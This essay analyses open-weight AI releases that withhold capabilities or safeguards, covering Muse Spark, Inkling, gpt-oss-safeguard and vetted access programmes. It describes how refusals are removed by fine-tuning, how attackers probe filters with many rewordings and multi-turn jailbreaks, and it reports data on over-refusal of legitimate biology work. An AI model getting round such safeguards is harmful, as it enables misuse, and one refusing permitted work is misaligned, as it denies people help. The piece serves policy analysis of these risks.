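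Mistral's case for withholding on safety grounds was even weaker by March 2026, because the Chinese company Alibaba had openly released Qwen3-TTS in January. Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, quotes its developers as saying that it can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, the same minimum that Mistral gives for Voxtral TTS. They trained it on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. The two models may differ in quality, but people could already use Qwen3-TTS to clone a voice on their own computers.

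Language models show a similar pattern, with some delay. Chinese open-weight models had roughly matched gpt-oss in biology, and the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. An American developer prevents little misuse by withholding an ability that Chinese open-weight models already have, though withholding a more advanced ability may prevent more until they catch up. General benchmark scores don't reliably show whether they have caught up, because two models with the same overall score can differ widely in virology or hacking. A developer needs scores on the particular ability, preferably from tests that someone else ran on its model and the Chinese one under the same conditions.

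However, a developer can calculate the marginal risk of one release correctly, and that calculation can still be a bad basis for a rule that applies to all releases. If five developers each release a slightly better cloning model that enables only 50 additional fraudsters, together they enable 250. Each release also becomes part of the existing risk against which the next developer measures its own. And if each developer publishes because another might, none of them withholds anything, even when all would prefer that everyone did.

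### When delay and extra cost still help

Supporters of withholding can accept most of this and reply that a barrier doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, since many people who would misuse a convenient tool won't spend a week restoring the withheld part. This is a good reply as long as each person has to do that work, but it is much less convincing once the first person to succeed publishes the result.

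| Model | Work for the first person | Work for everyone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | About half an hour of fine-tuning on eight processors, plus the research behind it | Downloading Anole |
| MegaTTS3 | Creating a replacement encoder, at an unknown cost | Downloading the complete model or uploading a clip to a web page |
| Pocket TTS | Copying the gated weights to another page | Downloading them without logging in |
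| Voxtral TTS | Developing the workaround and publishing the code | About an hour of computing for a short sample, with approximate results |
| AlphaFold 3 | Several months of work by a specialist team | Downloading an independent version |

Voxtral TTS is the only case here in which later users still face a noticeable obstacle. Needing an hour of computing and some technical skill might deter someone who wants to play a cruel joke on a colleague, but it would hardly deter an organised group that expects to steal thousands of dollars by imitating a company director. Neither has any reason to make the effort while Qwen3-TTS is available.

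Withholding deters casual misusers when the restored version isn't easy to find and no other supplier offers anything as good. It helps more if the remaining steps are also difficult. An amateur who wants to make a dangerous virus must still obtain materials and do laboratory work, and may give up if the model can't help with problems along the way. A phone fraudster needs little beyond the voice. This is one reason a withheld virology capability may be harder to get around than the speech cases suggest.

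Delay can also be worthwhile if someone uses the time. In the roughly four months before the complete MegaTTS3 appeared, a bank could have stopped accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In biology, where defences take years to develop, a few months would achieve less unless the developer had warned the relevant people beforehand. Even if nobody uses the time, a delay may spare the people whom criminals would have targeted during it.

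The delay also harms legitimate users. ByteDance's queue was mainly for academic work, so it would have been of little use to someone who had lost their voice to illness and wanted to restore it privately. The structural biologists who protested about AlphaFold 3 had to wait six months for the code, and those in industry never qualified for the weights. Such harms are easier to justify when withholding parts is an effective deterrent, but for voice cloning in 2026 the benefit looks small.

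### Why failures are easier to find

The cases above can't give a failure rate for withheld parts, because successful attempts to restore them are more likely to be recorded. People who restore an ability have good reasons to announce it, and they publish the result under a name, while those who try and give up rarely write about it. There is also no record of fraudsters who lost interest when they found that a model offered only preset voices. Well-known models attract more attempts, so the withheld parts of obscure models may have stayed private only because nobody has tried to restore them.

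There is also a bias in the other direction, because a criminal group or state laboratory that restores a dangerous ability will probably keep it secret, which makes the split look successful from outside. This bias matters most for the capabilities that developers have the strongest reasons to withhold.

Developers could get better evidence by hiring skilled outsiders to attack a split before release, on a fixed budget, and publishing the result whether or not the attack succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they reported how much fine-tuning their filtered models withstood. For a speech model, the developer could report how long a competent engineer took to restore voice cloning and how good the copied voice was. The developer would then know, before publishing the weights, whether cloning could be restored quickly on ordinary hardware.

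## Releasing a model without the safeguards that surround it

When a developer publishes a model's weights and withholds only its safeguards, the weights can do whatever the hosted model can do, so outsiders don't need to rebuild any missing capability. The added danger of the download depends on how much of the hosted model's safety came from the surrounding service rather than from the weights.

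### What a host can do

On a hosted service, a request for help with a dangerous virus has to get past an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter. The provider can also notice when twenty harmless-looking questions from one account over a month together describe a dangerous experiment, and close that account.

The model's trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights, and the developer never sees what users ask the model. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can usually train the refusals away.

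A host can also repair its protections. Before Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, outside testers found a handful of ways to get prohibited answers from it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company blocked most of them in Meta AI, the assistant that runs on the model, before the launch. If people had already downloaded copies of the model, Meta couldn't have done the same for those copies.

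### Muse Spark as a closed model

Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop*, it planned to release open versions of its next models eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the release would not add new levels of safety risk. Axios did not say which pieces. Its sources also expected some of the largest models to stay closed, and Axios thought Meta was protecting a competitive edge.

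Meta released Muse Spark that month as a closed model. People could use it only through Meta's own products, since Meta offered no interface for outside programmers. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

In its safety report of 28 April, Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risks "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta rates a risk "high" if releasing the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, for example by helping people with little training to make a biological weapon. The safeguards included refusals, measures to detect and deter people who persistently seek dangerous help, and monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods. Only the refusals could be released with the weights, so the lower rating applied to Meta AI and not to a copy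 that someone might download.

To find out what the model could do without safeguards, Meta ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse. One set of tasks covered steps that would otherwise stop an attacker, such as acquiring or producing a dangerous agent. Meta counted the tasks on which a model's answers were "possibly enabling" or "likely enabling". It gave the same tasks to three unnamed open-weight models, and the table shows the best of them.

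| Kind of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only version | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

On these tasks, someone who already had the best open-weight model would have gained little from an unprotected copy of Muse Spark. But there were only 44 tasks, and Muse Spark did better on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. It scored 49.7%, compared with 41.6% for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's earlier open models. The marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark in April was probably real but smaller than the "high" rating suggests, because that rating does not account for what people can already get elsewhere.

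Meta had also filtered the training data, but this can't have removed much of the relevant knowledge. Muse Spark answered 88.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The dangerous ability was still in the weights, and Meta was relying on safeguards to control it.

Meta AI refused 98% of the 501 prompts about dangerous biology in BioTIER, while Kimi K2.5 refused 21%. Meta ran this test on the complete assistant, including its filters, so the result doesn't show how often the model alone would have refused. Results in other areas suggest that the model's own resistance to misuse varies. When attackers disguised requests for help with hacking, 9.0% of attempts worked on the model alone and 8.2% on Meta AI, so the surrounding system added little protection. But when an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns, the model alone produced various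 kinds of prohibited content in 44.6% of cases. An attacker with a downloaded copy could have kept trying unnoticed, without fine-tuning the model.

Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning for this report because it assumed that users would not have the weights. That was reasonable for a hosted assistant, but it left the main threat to an open release untested. Meta committed to publishing further reports if it released the model in a substantially different way. In June, it decided that the same safeguards were adequate for a version that reasons for longer (Meta, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, 2026), but that version also ran only inside Meta AI.

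In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety as the reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology, as telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports. His explanation fits the safety report, since Meta could not attach its monitoring to a downloaded model, but it doesn't rule out the commercial motive Axios described a month earlier.

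### What changed with Muse Spark Open

On 10 August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay published the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models better than China's (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Both are arguments for openness in general, and neither is about whether Muse Spark had become safer in biology. Meta also released Muse Glimmer that day, a group of small open models trained to learn from the larger Muse Spark.

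Meta then released the weights of the larger model on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise concerns of their own. Meta's engineers, who help run the PyTorch software project, write on its website in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "without system guardrails". Meta was therefore trying to make up for the protections it could not publish by strengthening the safety training, which is built into the weights.

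In the announcement, Meta gives few details about how the open model differs from the hosted one. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon. It doesn't describe the extra training, compare the open model's refusals with those of the hosted system, or mention any test of malicious fine-tuning. Such a test matters because Meta supplied fine-tuning tools on the day it released the model. An attacker could use them to remove the refusals, although a model this large requires far more hardware than the small models in the academic experiments did.

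It is also hard to tell why Meta considered the risk acceptable in October but not in April. There are several possible explanations, and they would justify very different levels of confidence:

- Muse Spark 1.2 may have less dangerous knowledge than the first Muse Spark, in which case Meta withheld a capability as well as its safeguards.
- Meta may have counted the extra refusals as a lasting protection, which would be a mistake if outsiders can remove them cheaply.
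- Other open-weight models may have improved enough for Meta to judge that its own would add little risk.
- The standard may have changed. In April, Meta applied its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, whereas the October announcement refers to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

PyTorch says that Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model (the model before post-training), which counts against the first explanation. Meta had released 1.3 as a hosted model in early September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would publish the weights. Because the two models share a base, Meta can't have trained a separate base on cleaner data for the public release. It could still have filtered the data for both models or tried to suppress knowledge afterwards, but such suppression tends to be easy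 to reverse.

Meta lists seven companies that offer Muse Spark Open over the internet, including Groq and Together AI, and each can add filters and watch for abuse. But each host sees only its own customers, so someone who loses an account with one can open an account with another. People can also run the model themselves. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, which are expensive, but a small business or a determined individual could afford them.

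Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. It had introduced the model on 12 October, three days before the open release. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the new series builds on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3. Programmers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's own interface and its coding tool. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Zuckerberg had already told an interviewer in September that not everything Meta did was open source, though he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train advanced models and not release them at all (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*).

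Meta had therefore withheld the whole of Muse Wonder but only the safeguards around Muse Spark. The EU's AI Act may have given it another reason to divide its models this way. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the Act rewards such a split. Kitson explains that the Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk. Muse Spark Open may benefit little, because its licence restricts commercial use and a model this capable may well count as a systemic risk.

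### Testing Inkling without its refusals

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, holds that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard once a model's weights are public. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, it therefore fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested what those versions could do in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. They gave no new help with dangerous tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

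The company also ran its usual internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI, for example, tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the models would scheme or sabotage their work. None of the four found an ability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of models people could already download.

Thinking Machines' conclusion would still hold if every user removed the model's refusals. That makes it a better basis for publishing weights than the "moderate or lower" rating Meta described in April for its hosted assistant, which was valid only while Meta's safeguards worked.

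The test Thinking Machines describes is limited because training its models to comply reveals only what they already know. An attacker might also teach them something new, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their filtered models on dangerous biology. The company also gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the comparison with other models was.

A frontier model would probably fail this test. Inkling passed because it was not the most capable model available, and removing its refusals revealed nothing that people couldn't already download. If a developer removes the refusals from a leading model and finds that it gives better help with viruses than any open model does, the developer has to remove that capability or withhold the weights, because stronger refusals won't solve the problem. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models improve,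 and is interested in whether developers can remove dangerous specialist knowledge during training.

Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages so that the developer learns more before it gives up control. The developer could begin with hosted access for a small group, then open the hosted model to everyone and watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. A service like the company's own Tinker offers a stage in between, where users can fine-tune a model on their own data but the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can then maintain its safeguards and cut off anyone who abuses the service. Thinking Machines admits that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access. But a hospital that only wants to adapt a model to its own records could get most of what it needs without the developer losing control.

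### Whether a filter should be secret

A developer might leave its filters out of a release to avoid the work of packaging them or to hide how they work. Meta gives the second reason for not describing all of Muse Spark's safeguards, saying that disclosure would weaken them.

The case for secrecy is strongest when the hosted service also has monitoring. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one in every thousand rewordings of a dangerous request. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test ten thousand rewordings at home, find about ten that work, and send just one of them to the hosted model. Without a copy, the attacker has to test them on the service itself. If the provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the chance of getting through before then is

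1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%,

so an attacker would need about 50 accounts on average. Secrecy doesn't make the attack impossible, but it makes it slower and more conspicuous. The benefit disappears if the provider doesn't watch for repeated failures, because an attacker can then learn about the filter by sending it as many requests as necessary.

The opposing argument is Kerckhoffs's principle, which Sakamoto and colleagues apply to locked weights. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published the requirement that only the key of a military cipher should be secret. An army can change a captured key in minutes, while a new cipher takes years to design and distribute. Cryptographers have since added that public designs tend to be stronger because more people look for their flaws.

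The principle doesn't fully apply to filters. A well-designed cipher can withstand an attacker who knows everything about it except the key, because breaking it would take impractical amounts of computing. A filter has no key, and it sometimes misjudges text, so anyone who studies it closely enough will find texts it gets wrong. Publishing it helps honest researchers find those errors, but it also helps attackers find them, and there may always be more. The principle is still a useful warning against relying on secrecy alone, since employees and contractors may leak a filter, and patient attackers can reconstruct part of it from its decisions.

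Keeping a safety filter secret does nothing to protect a downloaded model, because an attacker can run the model without the filter. It also leaves honest businesses to find or build their own. A developer worried that publishing its filter would weaken its hosted service can publish a different one.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models without the protections of its own products. Less than three months later, in October 2025, it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text. An operator gives the model a written policy, such as a ban on instructions for growing dangerous viruses, and the text to check. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and then labels it. The licence allows anyone to use and modify both models. OpenAI itself uses a similar model, Safety Reasoner, which it has not published.

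OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on three tests. In the first, a model applies several policies to each text, and OpenAI counts the answer as correct only if the model gets all of them right. The other two use the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags.

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
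|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (unpublished) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking (hosted) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate how often the models judge a single policy correctly, because a model has to judge every policy for a text correctly to get credit. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The scores are more useful for comparing models. The published classifiers did much better on this test than the ordinary gpt-oss model, but OpenAI's private classifier scored about six points higher than the better published one. On the other two tests, the published and private classifiers had similar scores.

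OpenAI therefore released a safeguard almost as good as one of its own, but not the whole system around it. According to its report, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should examine, because such a model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. It sometimes lets an answer go out while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. A small business using gpt-oss-safeguard would have to design these arrangements itself. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples of a particular risk can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

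The design comes a little closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than a conventional filter does. The classifier is public, but each operator can write a private policy and change it within minutes without retraining. A policy still protects less well than a secret key, because an attacker can easily guess that a service forbids help with biological weapons, and a wording that confuses the model may work under many policies.

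Attackers might also manipulate the classifier through the text it reads. OpenAI tested whether a user could trick the models into writing a phrase their instructions prohibited. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the attempts, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The classifiers aren't meant for ordinary conversation, which this test used, so the figures don't measure how often a working filter would fail. But they identify a weakness that operators should check for, and operators know about it because OpenAI published both the models and the results.

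Publishing one filter could still help attackers against another, since a trick that works on one model sometimes works on others. Meta tested its assistant with two attacks that added strings of text researchers had developed against different models. Meta AI still refused about 93% of the dangerous biology requests under one attack and about 97% under the other. But these were fixed attacks that Meta could prepare for, and a filter closely related to a published one would probably share more of its weaknesses. This makes OpenAI more exposed than a company whose private filter has nothing in common with its public one.

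There is a strong argument for publishing some filter alongside open weights, but only a weak one for publishing the exact filter that protects a hosted service. Meta used to publish a filter alongside its open Llama models. In December 2023, it released Llama Guard, a model that checks the requests sent to other models and the answers they give. A company that keeps its hosted filter secret can still let outsiders attack it under supervision and publish how often they succeed, which gives the public some evidence of how well the filter works without giving attackers a copy.

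### Elasticsearch's paid security features

Open-core software companies have also withheld safeguards, usually to earn money. Businesses use Elasticsearch to store and search large amounts of data, such as customer records or website activity logs. Its developer, Elastic, sold the basic security features separately, beginning in 2015 with an add-on called Shield. These features let an operator require passwords, control which data each user could see, and encrypt traffic between machines. The free edition had none of them built in, so if an operator connected it directly to the internet, anyone who found the server could read or delete all the data on it.

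Many operators left their Elasticsearch servers exposed, and in January 2017 attackers wiped thousands of them and left notes demanding payment for the return of the data. On 20 May 2019, Elastic made the core security features free in versions 6.8.0 and 7.1.0 but still charged for more advanced ones, such as single sign-on. Amazon had released its own version of Elasticsearch with free security features two months earlier, so Elastic may have been responding to competition as much as to the exposed servers.

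The paywall can explain only part of why the data was exposed. The free edition of the database program MongoDB already included password protection, but it was off by default, so users who never turned it on were still unprotected. The same wave of attacks hit tens of thousands of MongoDB databases in early 2017.

Elasticsearch operators could also keep strangers out without paying Elastic. From version 2.0, released in October 2015, a standard installation accepted connections only from the computer it was running on, so an operator usually had to change a setting to expose it. Anyone who did so could still put the server behind a firewall or add a password check with other free software. These measures took more knowledge and effort than a built-in password would have.

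Exposures continued after the features became free. In July 2020, an attacker overwrote the data in thousands of unprotected databases, mostly Elasticsearch and MongoDB, without asking for money. Some of those servers were probably running versions from before the change, and others belonged to people who had not set up the free features. Elastic did not turn security on by default until version 8.0, in February 2022.

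The paywall probably made things worse for small organisations that would have used built-in password protection but wouldn't pay for it. Counts of exposed servers alone can't show how much worse, because the number of installations was also changing. A better test would compare the share of each version's installations that were exposed before the features became free, after they became free, and after Elastic switched them on by default. The MongoDB attacks suggest that switching the features on mattered at least as much as making them free.

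A business that builds a customer service assistant on Muse Spark Open is in a similar position to an Elasticsearch operator in 2017. It has a capable free program without the developer's protections, and it may not know what to add. Publishing a filter would help, but many businesses would probably not use it unless the software that runs the weights included it and turned it on by default. Commey's assumption that default protections stop some careless or opportunistic misuse seems most plausible in cases like this.

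Operators have less incentive to add safeguards to AI models, however. Thousands of Elasticsearch operators went without a password, even though it would have protected their own data. A filter against dangerous virology mostly protects other people, and the operator has to pay for it and tolerate its mistakes.

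## Deciding who may use the gated part

A developer that reserves a dangerous capability for approved users can check an applicant's passport, company registration or professional certificate, but none of these reveals what the applicant means to do with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet people who want fewer restrictions in cybersecurity or biology, though they do so on hosted services, not in open-core releases. Their programmes are examples of how vetting works in practice, but they don't show whether a published core would be safe.

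### One model with two levels of access

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any paying customer can use Fable. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this is normally Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos is for vetted users, and Anthropic loosens the model's safeguards in the field for which it has approved each user.

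Fable's restrictions are therefore safeguards, and someone who stole the weights would have all of Mythos's capabilities. The safeguards seem to interfere little with most science. On one test of research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But an average over many sciences is weak evidence about virology. Anthropic charges the same price per token for both models, so it doesn't earn more per request by moving a customer to the gated one.

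### What applicants have to prove

Security workers apply for looser safeguards through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
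| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

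Red Team Access requires evidence of experience. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

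Anthropic mostly vets organisations and leaves them to vet their staff. On its Team plan, approval covers every user in the account. On larger plans, the customer's administrators choose who gets access. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest honestly to their own security measures, which in the two higher tiers include background checks on staff.

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team.

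Access for biologists has been more restricted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on subjects with both harmful and beneficial uses, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks help with weapons. Anthropic enrolled its first life scientists in a Mythos programme in August and now accepts applications from others.

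Specialised biology models, such as those that design proteins, are harder to gate in this way because many come from university groups that publish the weights and have no staff to vet users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has argued for managed access, in which the developer varies access according to the risk of the tool and the needs of the user. Two forms of this are Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3's weights to academics on request and Özcan and colleagues' proposal to let credentialed researchers download risky models. Both give the user a copy of the model.

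### Qualified people with dangerous projects

These checks are good at excluding strangers who pretend to be security firms or laboratories, but much weaker against real scientists who want to do something dangerous.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that in five cases it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). A check of professional credentials would not have separated these people from other scientists, so Anthropic needed to see how they were using the model. Even so, the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, since much legitimate research could also support one.

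An older and worse example is from 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle whether he was the sender. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any test of professional need.

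Approval is therefore only a first step. The developer also has to notice when an approved user starts doing something alarming and be able to stop them. Its ability to do both depends on how it grants access.

### A laboratory that loses a credential

Suppose a university virology laboratory has permission to use a model's virology capability. On a Friday evening, a thief steals a researcher's laptop and whatever the laboratory uses to access the capability, and nobody notices until Monday.

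If the developer hosts the model, the thief can sign in as the researcher. At 200 questions a day, the thief could ask 600 before the laboratory reports the theft and the developer closes the account, though a well-informed thief may need answers to only ten. The developer can then read the questions to work out how serious the loss was, but it can't take back the answers.

Anthropic's security rules for its cybersecurity programme would reduce this risk. Organisations must replace API keys, the passwords that let software use the service, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. The higher tiers require a phishing-resistant login method, and Defense Access will also require one from 15 December 2026.

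Hosted services don't always keep a record, though. Anthropic normally stores conversations with Mythos for 30 days, but some customers are exempt and can use the cybersecurity programme without any retention. If the virology laboratory were exempt, Anthropic might know that someone had used the account but not what they had asked. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records on infrastructure they control, while its automated monitoring still checks them. This would help a hospital with confidential data, but a thief who broke into the hospital's systems might also reach the records.

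If the developer had instead sent the laboratory a virology module, the laptop might contain both the module and the public core. The thief could run them together offline for as long as they liked. The developer would know only when the laboratory had downloaded the module. Closing the laboratory's account would stop it from getting the next version, but the stolen copy would still work. If the thief posted the module online, anyone with the public core could use it.

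A leaked key would unlock every downloaded copy of the published weights. It would also be harder to trace than a leaked module, because a developer could put a different hidden mark in each laboratory's module, but laboratories that unlock the same weights would normally share one key.

| | Hosted service | Module sent to the user | Key to published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can log | Requests and answers, unless the customer is exempt | Who downloaded the module, and when | Who received the key, and when |
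| Can the provider withdraw access? | Yes, by closing the account | Only to later versions | Only to later weights with a new key |
| Cost of one leak | Misuse until someone notices | Lasting access for anyone who gets the module | Lasting access for anyone who gets the key, on every copy already downloaded |

Each kind of leak has happened or has a close parallel. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group for using stolen customer credentials to reach AI models that Microsoft hosted, and for reselling the access to people who wanted to make prohibited images. Microsoft could revoke the credentials. Meta had no such remedy in 2023, when someone posted the weights of its first Llama model online about a week after Meta released them to researchers who had applied. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared privately. Mistral had watermarked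 that copy, but a watermark can only help identify the source of a leak, not retrieve the file.

No one has reported a leaked key to a tiered language model, which is unsurprising because the only published examples are for research. A leak could resemble what happened in 2007, when people published a key that unlocked films on HD DVD and Blu-ray. The industry could change the key for new discs, but the old key still unlocked the discs it had already sold.

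The number of approved users matters much more for modules and keys than for a hosted service. If each of n institutions independently has a probability p of leaking its copy in a year, then

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each institution independently has a 1% chance of leaking its module, the probability of at least one leak is about 18% for 20 institutions and 87% for 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but 200 is roughly the number of organisations that had access to Mythos in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). One leaked module can be copied for everyone, so a developer that sends out modules has to choose between serving many laboratories and keeping the capability contained. A developer with 200 hosted accounts would probably also have a credential leak, but it could close that account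 and continue serving the other 199.

The power to withdraw access also makes honest users dependent on the host and its government. In 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Turner reported in DIGIT, a technology news site, that the company was preparing to restore access worldwide after the US lifted its export controls. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations once the government approved. A laboratory with its own copy of a module could have kept working during the suspension. I don't expect the benefit of uninterrupted access to outweigh the harm of a permanent leak when a module helps with dangerous viruses, but it might for a less dangerous capability.

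### Who gets turned away

Attackers are rare among applicants, so even a careful developer rejects more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are dangerous, and the developer rejects 90% of those 10 and 5% of everyone else. It admits one attacker and refuses about 500 honest applicants, so roughly 98% of its refusals are mistakes. These error rates are invented, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its own.

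There is better evidence about the safeguards that lead people to seek gated access. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. This suggests that Anthropic now considers most of the earlier blocking unnecessary. Virologists and toxicologists gained little, because Anthropic still barred work in their fields that could also help an attacker. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that month that Fable would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, and that most researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the weaker Opus models.

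Approval doesn't end the problem either. Anthropic warns that members of its cybersecurity programme may still run into refusals for work their tier allows.

Access conditions designed for large institutions put small ones at a disadvantage. A university laboratory can't join OpenAI's life science programme without an OpenAI service agreement, however good its biosafety. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is more accommodating, since individuals can join the lowest tier and small firms have their own list of acceptable evidence. An organisation with no security team can also hire an approved firm, whose staff use the model and hand over only the finished work. That suits a hospital that wants its software checked, but would suit a virologist less well, because research often depends on asking follow-up questions.

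Foreign institutions have also had to wait. Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* reports that the first 50 or so partners, admitted in April 2026, were mostly US companies. By late May they had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious security weaknesses. Fixing widely used software protects its users everywhere, but organisations outside the programme couldn't use Mythos to search their own systems. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations across some 15 countries and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that later expansions would also include groups overseas.

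Nationality can still count against an applicant indirectly. In October, Anthropic said its considerations include an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries about a powerful hacking tool, but an honest security firm may be at a disadvantage because of its country's laws, which it can't change.

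### Developers or public bodies as gatekeepers

Developers have practical advantages in vetting users themselves. They know what their models can do, they see how approved people use them, and they can suspend an account immediately. Anthropic found its five biology cases by looking at how people used its models, which an outside body that only issued certificates would not have seen. A developer can also change its rules as quickly as its models improve.

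But a developer that vets its own customers has reasons to favour large ones, and applicants have little protection against a bad decision. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides. Vetting by developers is also voluntary, so someone refused by one company can apply to a less careful one. Discussing the September cases in *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic chose to block the scientists and that no law provides a similar barrier.

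A public body could set one standard for all developers, hear appeals and use information that companies don't have. The United States already does something like this for dangerous pathogens. A laboratory that wants to keep the Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks the people who will have access to it. A developer could accept that registration as evidence that a virology laboratory is genuine. But requiring registration would exclude laboratories abroad and many vaccine researchers who never handle listed pathogens.

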